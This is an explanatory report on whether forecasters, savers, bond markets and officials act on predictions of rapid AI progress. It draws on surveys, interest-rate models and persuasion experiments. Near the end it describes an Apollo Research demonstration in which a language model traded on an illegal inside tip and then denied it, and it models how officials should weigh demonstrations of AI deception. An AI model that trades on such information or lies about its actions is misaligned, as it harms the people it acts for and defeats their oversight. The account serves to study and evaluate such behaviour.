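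Todd isn't a neutral judge. He argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, he sits on the LEAP panel, and he chose which predictions to examine. But he also reports his own wrong predictions, most of which underestimated the pace of progress. His comparison makes it harder to dismiss the leaders' forecasts just because they profit from them, though it doesn't prove that the leaders were sincere, since someone can exaggerate and still turn out right by luck.

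### Forecasts that events overtook

The panel made some of its largest errors about mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of math problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The table compares several of the panel's forecasts, including the one for FrontierMath, with what happened. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

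| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

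The panel also forecast progress on a harder goal in mathematics, the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, only one of which had been solved by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September of that year. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. An earlier survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024, gave a later median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

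Todd notes that in September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem, called Navier–Stokes, concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

How much an early event counts against a forecast of 60% by 2040 depends on how much of that probability fell in the first year or so. Wladawsky-Berger gives the median expert's forecast for 2030 as 20%. If we spread that evenly from the survey to the end of 2030, the chance of success by the end of 2026 was about 5%. This miss could have been bad luck, but the other forecasts in the table were too slow as well. These misses aren't independent, because one error, such as expecting AI to improve at its pre-2024 rate, could have caused them all.

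Suppose an observer initially trusted the panel's 5% forecast and a faster forecaster's 50% equally. Once she accepts the Navier–Stokes solution, she should trust the faster forecaster about ten times as much as the panel, at least about mathematics. She shouldn't automatically do the same for economic growth. Todd points out that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

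Even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts of AI progress are among the fastest, reported in spring 2026 that coding agents had improved faster than it had expected over the previous few months. Todd says its scenario *AI 2027* has still been one of the more accurate predictions, with events moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the LEAP experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only a little, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts may have been too slow to learn, but a large jump on a test needn't change someone's view of 2040. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdil, who has long timelines because he thinks such tests are a poor guide to when AI will match people, not necessarily because he expects slow progress on them. A high FrontierMath score surprises him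 much less than it surprises someone who expected the tests to stay hard.

### Acting on a forecast that was too slow

A year later, someone who acted on a slow forecast can look the same as someone who ignored a fast one. For example, the head of a mathematics department in autumn 2025 might expect a loss of 100 if AI starts to solve famous problems by 2030, because her doctoral programme would be preparing students for work that no longer exists. Redesigning the programme immediately would cost 15 and halve that loss.

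She takes the panel's 20% as her forecast. The redesign is then worth 0.2 × 100 × 0.5 = 10, less than it costs, so she leaves the programme alone. She isn't underreacting, even though her forecast soon turns out to be too slow. A colleague who gives the same event a 60% chance values the redesign at 30 and should go ahead. If he does nothing, he is underreacting unless he has some other reason not to act.

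The two would need different help. Better evidence about the pace of AI, or a more accurate forecaster to listen to, might have changed her decision. More evidence of the same kind would probably have done little for him, because he already had a forecast that justified acting. An observer who sees only two unchanged programmes in 2026 can't tell which kind of help each person needed, so it is useful to record people's forecasts before the event.

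Her excuse also has a limit, because by December 2026 the event has happened and its probability is 100%. A redesign started that late may prevent only a quarter of the loss, but that is still worth 25, and the redesign costs 15. If she accepts those figures and the programme is unchanged a year from now, she can no longer blame the forecast.

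## What savings and bond prices show

Someone who bases her retirement savings on a forecast of rapid AI progress loses money if the forecast is wrong, so her savings may be better evidence of what she believes than a survey answer. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, and he has acted on that forecast. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares still has the retirement account he opened at Google but hasn't paid into it for about ten years.

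Acting on a forecast of rapid AI progress is expensive if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Someone who stopped saving $10,000 a year for retirement in 2016, and would have earned 5% a year after inflation, now has about $126,000 less in savings, although she has had an extra $100,000 to spend or give away.

### Who has stopped saving?

Similar stories circulate among people who work on AI safety. At a London party in 2022, for example, an alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. But other people in the same circles say they still pay into theirs. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Both early replies were in favor of keeping one's savings, one on the grounds that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still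 needs a plan for the other 20%.

These are anecdotes from a small group, many of whom chose their jobs because they fear AI. They may not represent even that group, since a researcher who has stopped saving for retirement makes a better story than one who saves every month.

Elon Musk offers a more optimistic reason to stop saving. He predicts that within a decade or two AI will create so much wealth that nobody will need to save. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, replies that the basic laws of economics will still apply. Few savers seem ready to rely on Musk's prediction. In a poll reported in Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, only 6% of about 200 newsletter readers said they would let AI take care of their future. The readers chose to respond, so the figure is only a rough guide even to the newsletter's audience.

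A better survey covers US workers, though it asks about jobs, not timelines. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) used a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 heads of household and looked at those who had jobs in December 2024 and December 2025. About 10% of the workers in the later survey feared losing their own job to AI. After allowing for income, age and other differences, these workers were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, though one might expect them to save more while they still had wages.

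They may have had less money to spare. In 2025, 35% of workers who could afford less than the year before expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. The survey also counted saving separately from investing, so workers who planned to buy shares instead of adding to a bank account could have said they would save less.

No survey seems to cover both AI experts' timelines and their pension contributions. Even one that did would not be enough to tell whether the experts act on their forecasts.

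### Same timeline, different savings

A person who expects AI either to cause human extinction or to make everything she wants free has a reason to spend now, because her savings would be useless in the first case and nearly useless in the second. But if AI takes her job and she still has to pay for food and rent, she will need her savings more than she does now.

Suppose two researchers both give a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before they retire. The table shows how they divide up the possibilities and how much a dollar saved today would be worth to them in each case, compared with an ordinary retirement.

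| Situation at retirement | Value of a saved dollar | Researcher who fears extinction | Researcher who fears unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Extinction | 0 | 30% | 5% |
| Abundance for everyone | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Wages disappear, prices remain | 3 | 10% | 35% |

A saved dollar is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.80 on average to the first researcher, so she should save less than she would without AI. It is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 to the second, so he should save more. An observer who knew only that she had cut her pension contributions and he had raised his might wrongly conclude that they disagreed about when AI would arrive.

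Soares expects AI to kill everyone, so not paying into a pension fits his forecast. He told an interviewer, "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy." An economist who expects AI to push down wages could take rapid progress just as seriously and pay as much into a pension as the law allows.

### Saving in proportion

Some people with short timelines multiply the amount they would otherwise save by their estimate of the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before they retire. Someone who would normally save 20% of her income, and who thinks there is a 40% chance that it won't arrive by then, would save 8%.

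The rule's main weakness is that it plans for an average of possible futures, when she will retire in only one of them. If AI doesn't arrive, she will have only 40% of the retirement fund she wanted. How much that matters depends on how strongly she dislikes being comfortable in one part of her life and poor in another. Economists express this aversion to uneven consumption as a number. When it is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, and when it is 2, a quarter as much.

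A model with one working life, one retirement and no interest shows the effect. It uses the rule's assumption that savings are worthless once transformative AI arrives.

1. Without AI, she saves 20% and spends 80%, so she saves 0.25 for every dollar she spends.
2. With a 40% chance of needing the money, she should multiply this ratio by 0.4 if her aversion is 1, and by the square root of 0.4, or 0.63, if it is 2.
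3. The ratio becomes 0.10 in the first case and 0.158 in the second. She should therefore save 9.1% or 13.7% of her income, compared with the rule's 8%.

With an aversion of 2, she should save about two-thirds of the usual amount as a hedge, even though she thinks she will probably never need the money.

The rule also ignores the possibility that her wages disappear and she has to live on her savings. Someone who expects to lose her job before AI makes everything cheap should save more than the rule recommends, and so should someone whose employer adds money to each contribution. But a young worker can start with a low savings rate and raise it if AI is slow to arrive, although she will have missed some years of returns.

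### Interest rates as a forecast

A government that borrows has to offer enough interest to persuade people to lend money instead of spending it. Long-term interest rates should therefore reflect how much lenders expect to need money in the future. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to infer investors' AI timelines from *real interest rates*, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation.

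They argued that investors who expect transformative AI soon will demand high real rates whether they expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. This removes the difficulty of telling extinction from abundance, because both push interest rates up. In words, their formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly extinction risk − a term for uncertainty.

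Impatience is how much people prefer a dollar's worth of consumption now to the same consumption in a year, even if they will be no richer. With impatience of 1%, an aversion of 1 and no uncertainty, the formula gives these rates:

| Expected growth per year | Yearly extinction risk | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3% |
| 2% | 3% | about 6% |
| 10% | 0 | 11% |
| 30% | 0 | 31% |

The uncertainty term lowers the rate because people save more when they are unsure how rich they will be. It equals half the variance of growth times the square of the aversion. If growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, meaning it could easily turn out that much higher or lower than expected, the term is 0.5 points at an aversion of 1 and 2 points at an aversion of 2.

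Hardly anyone is certain that growth will reach 10%, so a more realistic investor might see a 20% chance of ten years of 10% growth and an 80% chance of ten years of 2%. At an aversion of 1, she would accept about 4.2% on a ten-year loan, which is 1.2 points more than if she saw no chance of a boom. A simple average of the interest rates she would accept in each case is 4.6%, but she gives the ordinary decade extra weight because she would need the money more then.

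Fear of extinction has a larger effect. An investor who gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the next ten years would want about 7 percentage points more interest a year on a ten-year loan. If most investors agreed with Soares, governments would struggle to borrow at their usual rates.

The argument assumes that people save less when they expect to be richer or to die sooner. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used data from up to 89 countries and found that real interest rates were higher where professional forecasters expected more growth. There are no good data on how rates respond to extinction risk, so they rely on evidence of how people respond to their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the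 gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

### Slow timelines or blind markets?

The 30-year real interest rate in the US averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or had badly misjudged it.

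Those rates date from around the release of ChatGPT, so they can't show what investors believe in late 2026. But in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, recorded in March 2026, Halperin discussed why interest rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

The level of interest rates can't reliably show whether investors give transformative AI a modest probability. In their original post, Chow and colleagues assume ordinary growth of 2%, for which the formula predicts a real rate of 3%. Their later paper assumes growth of 1% per person, which gives 2%. That one-point difference is almost as large as the effect of a 20% chance of a ten-year boom. A low rate is therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth or early extinction, but it does little to show that they have ruled out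 either.

Bond prices also don't show that investors expect AI itself to progress slowly. If investors think, like the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, that even rapid progress would add little to growth, the prospect of it would barely raise real rates. Bond prices therefore don't reveal whether an investor thinks capable AI is far away or expects it in 2029 but thinks the economy will take decades to adjust.

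If investors are wrong, someone with a more accurate forecast can profit. Suppose a bond pays a single sum in 30 years, and its real yield (the yearly return to a buyer who holds it to the end) jumps from 2% to 5%. The bond's price falls by 58%, and anyone who had bet against it makes a large profit. Chow and colleagues estimate that at least $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone. They also suggest that philanthropists who expect AI soon could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

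People with short timelines may have good reasons not to make this bet. It pays only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful, and someone who bets too early can run out of money before that happens. A researcher who expects extinction with little warning would gain nothing from the bet, even if they were right about bonds.

Companies' investment plans suggest more optimism than bond prices do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter infer that investors expect high but very uncertain economic growth. Shareholders can accept that uncertainty because their possible gains are so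 large, whereas bondholders receive only a fixed payment.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

Changes in yields over a few weeks may be more informative than their level, because impatience and population ageing, which also affect yields, don't change much in that time. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

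Yields fell around the release of new models, whereas the formula implies that they should have risen if the models made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted for about six weeks after the release. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

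Many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often an equally large change occurred around random dates in the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, this happened about 4% of the time, after allowing for the many kinds of bond they tested. With a 30-day window, it happened 13% of the time, too often to rule out chance by the usual standard.

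They then sorted the releases by their effect on Metaculus forecasts. The median date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the date closer. Random dates would match that fall less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. The direction of the pattern stayed the same when they removed any three releases, and when they controlled for economic news and stock market volatility.

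Yields showed no clear change around the 13 "slower" releases, though one might have expected them to rise. One reason may be that even these models were good news in other ways. After their release, forecasters became slightly more confident, on average, that human-level AI would exist by 2040. An earlier version of the study, published by Andrews and Farboodi in September 2025, used only releases from 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell.

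Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their result makes it less likely that investors are ignoring it entirely, but a reaction of a tenth of a point doesn't show that they think it is probable. The effects of individual releases are also hard to separate because the releases came so close together, with 16 of the 30 dates falling in 2025.

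The investors' reasoning is harder to determine. Taken literally, a formula like that of Chow and colleagues implies that each release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that bonds no longer matter. If the effects of all 30 releases were permanent, either expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, more than half the recent US average, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. In the second case, the chance must have been at least 2.93% before the releases, which should have added about 3 points to real rates. But real rates were only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes surprisingly large and doubt the model's assumptions.

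### Why good news about AI might lower yields

One possibility is precautionary saving. If AI makes people less sure of their future income, they may want more safe assets, which pushes bond prices up and yields down. The bond investor PIMCO thinks AI could lower interest rates in this way over the next few years, even if it raises growth in the long run. The evidence for this is weak so far. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, uncertainty about the whole economy's growth played very little part, and the American workers who feared for their jobs expected to save less. But those workers probably own few bonds, so wealthier savers who were just as worried could still have pushed yields down.

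PIMCO also suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances. US debt would then be safer, so lenders would accept a lower return. But if this were the main reason, insurance against a US default should have become systematically cheaper around the releases, and it didn't.

Another explanation is that the gains will go to few people. The formula uses the growth in the bondholder's own consumption. Suppose the economy grows by 11% a year, but the people who lend to the government own few AI shares and expect their spending to fall by 1% a year as their wages shrink. With impatience of 1% and an aversion of 1, they would accept a real rate of 1 − 1 = 0%. A model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), gives a similar result. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls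 to nearly zero, while the extra return for holding shares grows from 6% to more than 20%.

Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection and thought people gave it too much weight. Rich people influence asset prices more than poor people, so if a small elite expects to become extremely wealthy, its members will be reluctant to save, which should still push interest rates up. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone. The disagreement is partly about what the rich do with new wealth. Some economists expect them to save most of it, in which case their demand for safe assets such as bonds would lower yields.

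Even if growth makes everyone richer, people may still want more money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only makes today's goods cheaper, people will soon value an extra dollar less. But if it also leads to a drug that adds 30 healthy years to a life, even a rich person will want to have saved for it. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise in this case, or if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. In both cases, expecting extinction would still raise rates.

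Andrews and Farboodi cite a study by Daniel Björkegren, who found that bond yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. This difference would make sense if investors think open models spread the gains more widely, though they may have had other reasons.

Unequal gains don't always lower interest rates, either. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households save because their wealth when AI arrives will determine how much of AI's labour they control, and interest rates rise beforehand. Yields could therefore rise or fall when savers fear being left with no wages and no share in the machines.

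## Do demonstrations and first-hand use of AI change minds?

Most savers and investors know AI forecasts only from reading about them. If experts stay calm because they have never experienced rapid AI progress, or because they don't feel it coming, using a capable system or watching one work should change what they do. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by giving randomly chosen people a forecast, a political statement or a task to do with AI, and comparing them with people who received something else.

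Experiments on demonstrations and first-hand use can measure opinions (someone says she is more worried), intentions (she says she will sign a petition) or actions (she signs it). The claim that experts underreact is about their actions, but most of the experiments measure only opinions, and most of the participants are members of the public rather than experts.

### Telling people that AI is near

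UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that transformative AI would threaten jobs, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no date. All three texts described experts who expected machines to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses.

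Earlier dates made people no more worried about job losses than later ones, although construal level theory predicts that the nearest date should worry people most. Earlier dates also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that reading any of the texts modestly raised worry about unemployment but didn't change views on policy.

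If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size usually detects a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation, so the experiment probably didn't miss a large effect.

However, a reader in 2024 who saw the date 2026 may have found the danger closer but the warning harder to believe, and the two reactions could have cancelled out. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the control group, perhaps because its date sounded more credible. An expert whose own median forecast is 2030 wouldn't have this reason to doubt the warning, so the result is weaker evidence about her than about the public.

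Zhang had found something similar before chatbots became popular. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) reports three experiments in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

### Using AI and working for an algorithm

Information alone may be too weak to change minds. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested first-hand use instead. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who already had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone improved an email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated passage. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to work without it.

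The ChatGPT users saw no greater risk to their own jobs, although Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that they would become more afraid of losing their jobs and more hostile to AI. The users were more likely than the control group to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They also supported more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

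The researchers think this happened because users expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who wouldn't. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. The other changes fit the affect heuristic, since people who had just found a tool helpful also thought it less dangerous.

These are all opinions, and the median participant finished the whole survey in 28 minutes. Many had presumably used ChatGPT before, so they had less to learn from the experiment. More importantly, using a chatbot to tidy an email in 2023 doesn't show people what it is like to lose a job to AI, or to live in an economy where machines do most mental work. The experiment is good evidence that a short, pleasant session with AI doesn't alarm people, but much weaker evidence about how an engineer reacts after watching AI agents take over most of her coding.

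In another experiment, an algorithm had some power over the participants. In February 2023, researchers recruited more than 1,500 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers could hope for an eight-minute task that paid $3 or a duller one that paid $1. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- A computer algorithm or a member of the personnel team decided who did which task.
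- The worker got the task she preferred, or the other one.
- The task involved sorting or rating experts' comments about the benefits of AI, its harms, or the fashion industry.

Having an algorithm as a boss affected how well people worked, how long they spent and whether they were willing to work. But neither having an algorithm as a boss nor getting the worse task from it had a detectable effect on whether they wanted governments to use AI for public decisions. The comments did change workers' views, even when they contradicted the workers' earlier opinions, and the change was still there several days later.

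This is nearly the reverse of what the description-experience gap would suggest. Experience changed behaviour on the job but not opinions about policy, while reading changed opinions. The workers may not have connected a hiring program with the use of AI in government. They also had to read the comments carefully because they were paid to classify them, whereas a survey respondent can skim a paragraph about 2030.

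The lasting change is also more credible because the final survey seemed to come from a different employer, which gave workers little reason to write answers that would please the first one.

A demonstration can influence opinions when it is about the viewer's own job. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues that showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task of their own occupation. The videos affected workers' support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not their support for ordinary redistribution.

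*Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video about international relations with written versions. The video changed people's feelings and policy preferences about as much as plain text of similar length, and slightly less than text with pictures.

### From opinions to signatures

Battiston and colleagues recorded an action, which the other studies did not. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, while a control group read none. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

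| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Participants could also choose one of three petitions and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign it on Change.org. Of all participants, about 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did.

Some of the others may have meant it but lost interest when they had to open another website and sign in public. But the 43% predicted badly what people would do. Expert surveys about AI mostly collect statements of this kind, and signing a petition is far easier than changing a career.

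The balanced statement increased people's demand for government action but made them about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by about the same amount. One possible reason for the balanced statement's mixed effect is that good arguments on both sides convince people that the issue matters but leave them unsure which petition to support.

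Detecting an effect on actual signatures is harder because so few people signed. With about 2,700 people in each statement group and 3,300 in the control group, a statement would have to raise or lower signing by almost a percentage point, or nearly a third of its normal level, for the effect to be distinguishable from chance.

A campaign that alarms people about AI could also make them less politically active. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes research by teams in Munich and Vienna that included survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. The teams found that people who believe AI destroys more jobs than it creates become less satisfied with democracy and take less part in political debates about technology.

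Two registered trials may soon provide more evidence on actions. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) was planned for June 2026 with 1,500 participants. One video explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and a control video covers an unrelated topic in economics. The trial asks for opinions and records whether people sign up to improve their skills. The registry entry contains no results. Because the videos don't demonstrate AI, any results will show only the effect of a lesson in economics. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026), a trial on beliefs about AI progress and decisions about learning, was due to end in September.

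### AI experts and local officials

Studies of experts and officials deserve more weight here, even though they are smaller and messier than the studies of the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", on a five-point scale, spent up to five minutes reading a text, and then rated the statements again.

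Each expert read one of four texts, assigned at random. The first, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was about the difficulty of making advanced AI do what people want. The second was Bill Joy's well-known warning about other technologies. The third was an emotional near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was the baseline, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

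The experts became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the magazine article.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. If Field had compared only the final answers of two such groups, he could have reliably detected only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. He also asked everyone before the reading, which makes the test more sensitive. It could still easily miss a shift of a fifth of a point, so the result is evidence only against a large change of mind.

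Experts may also have had good reasons not to change their minds. Someone who already knows Russell's argument learns nothing new from reading it, so she shouldn't change her view. Others read the text and rejected it. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending trends from a graph, since by the same logic transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows.

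Field suspects that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. For example, 63% knew little or nothing about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like self-preservation. Experts who knew less about such ideas were also less concerned. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so their concern may have led to their knowledge. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the readings might also have had a slightly larger effect, though they took only five minutes.

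Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. His survey measured the experts' opinions about danger but didn't ask what they had done about AI or meant to do. Before reading anything, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so for many the question was already what to do about their concern.

American local officials changed their minds more, over a longer period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares 524 officials who answered in 2022 with 504 who answered in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rise was probably between about 12 and 24 points, so it was almost certainly large.

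The officials' support for retraining, a robot tax, privacy rules and regulation of AI deployment did not change significantly. Their overall view of AI's impact was also fairly stable, although officials in 2023 were more pessimistic about its effects on the economy and democracy and expected more misinformation. Like the economists who signed *We Must Act Now*, the officials agreed more easily that action was needed than on which measures to take.

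The 18-point rise is much larger than the 6.7 points that a pessimistic statement produced in the petition study. But we can't tell from this comparison whether a year of living with chatbots persuades people better than a paragraph does, because the two surveys questioned different officials and the year also brought open letters, congressional hearings and extensive news coverage. We also don't know how many officials had used ChatGPT, or whether those who had were the ones who favoured regulation. The same survey included a prompt about children who will be alive in 2100, intended to make a distant future feel closer, but it had no significant effect.

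### Why 79% said three minutes had changed their minds

A much smaller study, Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, seems to contradict this. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about the dangers of AI. They spent about three minutes in total reading the text and answering questions, and 79% then said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson concludes that opinions about AI are easy to influence.

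The difference comes largely from how he asked. Wilson asked people whether the reading had affected their concern, without measuring their concern beforehand. They could answer that they were less concerned, that nothing had changed, or that they were slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Someone who picked one of these five answers at random would have a 60% chance of reporting more concern and a 20% chance of reporting less. Only 2% reported less, so people weren't answering at random, but the choices made it obvious which answer the researcher expected.

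A reader can also tick "slightly more concerned" to say that the text was interesting or well argued. If she would have rated her concern at 6 out of 10 both before and after reading, she hasn't changed her mind, but she still counts towards the 79%. To answer accurately, she would have to remember how worried she was three minutes earlier and compare that with her concern now, and people aren't good at this.

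The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many people would have reported more concern after reading about something else. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who had an extra reason to be encouraging.

The texts may still have had some effect. A story about people gradually losing control of AI raised readers' concern the most, by an average of 1.88 on a scale where 3 is "much more concerned", compared with 1.24 for an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals. But with about 25 readers for each text, differences that large could easily be due to chance.

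A better design records people's estimates before showing them new information. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), employers estimated how far machines could take over the work of four occupations. Some then saw experts' figures next to their own, while a control group saw only its own figures again. Everyone could revise their estimates before answering questions about hiring and firing. Researchers can then measure how much each person's estimates changed, subtract the change in the control group, and check whether hiring and firing plans changed too.

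### Demonstrations for officials

People who want governments to prepare for AI often prefer to give officials a demonstration. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, for example, delegates could see an experiment by the evaluation group Apollo Research in which a language model managed a company's investments. The model received an illegal inside tip, traded on it, and then denied having done so. The presenters explained that the company, the money and the tip were all fictional.

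Organisers of demonstrations sometimes openly try to affect people's feelings. Brookings' *exploring the impact of language models* presents a conversation between language models and the economist David Autor about the automation of mental work. Its organiser wanted the models' contributions to remind readers of AI's growing abilities "at both a cognitive and visceral level".

Neither event had a randomly chosen audience, so we can't know whether it changed what anyone did. An official who arranges to see a demonstration is probably interested in AI already, and might have supported a new law without seeing it.

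The usual objection to staged demonstrations is that they prove little because the organisers arranged for them to succeed. The *likelihood ratio* makes this precise. It is the probability of seeing the demonstration if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger isn't real. To update her view, an official multiplies her odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

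Suppose the official gives a 20% chance that a new model has a serious tendency to deceive people, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A model with this tendency deceives the user in 30% of test runs. If the model doesn't have it, something similar happens by accident in 5% of runs.

1. The organisers run the test once in front of her, and the model deceives the user. The ratio is 30 ÷ 5 = 6, so her odds become 1.5 and her probability rises to 60%.
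2. Now suppose they run the test 20 times in private and show her a recording of a run that worked. If the danger is real, they are almost certain to get at least one such run (1 − 0.7²⁰ = 99.9%). If it isn't, they still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰).
3. The ratio is now only 99.9 ÷ 64 = 1.6. Her odds become 0.39 and her probability rises to just 28%.

She sees the same thing in both cases. If the organisers had scripted the model's words, they would have had a recording whether or not the danger was real, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her estimate should stay at 20%.

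Telling her the number of attempts makes the demonstration much more informative, in either direction:

| What the official learns | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| One run, which worked | 6 | 60% |
| A run that worked, from 20 whose results she doesn't know | 1.6 | 28% |
| 6 of 20 runs worked | about 650 | over 99% |
| 1 of 20 runs worked | 0.02 | under 1% |

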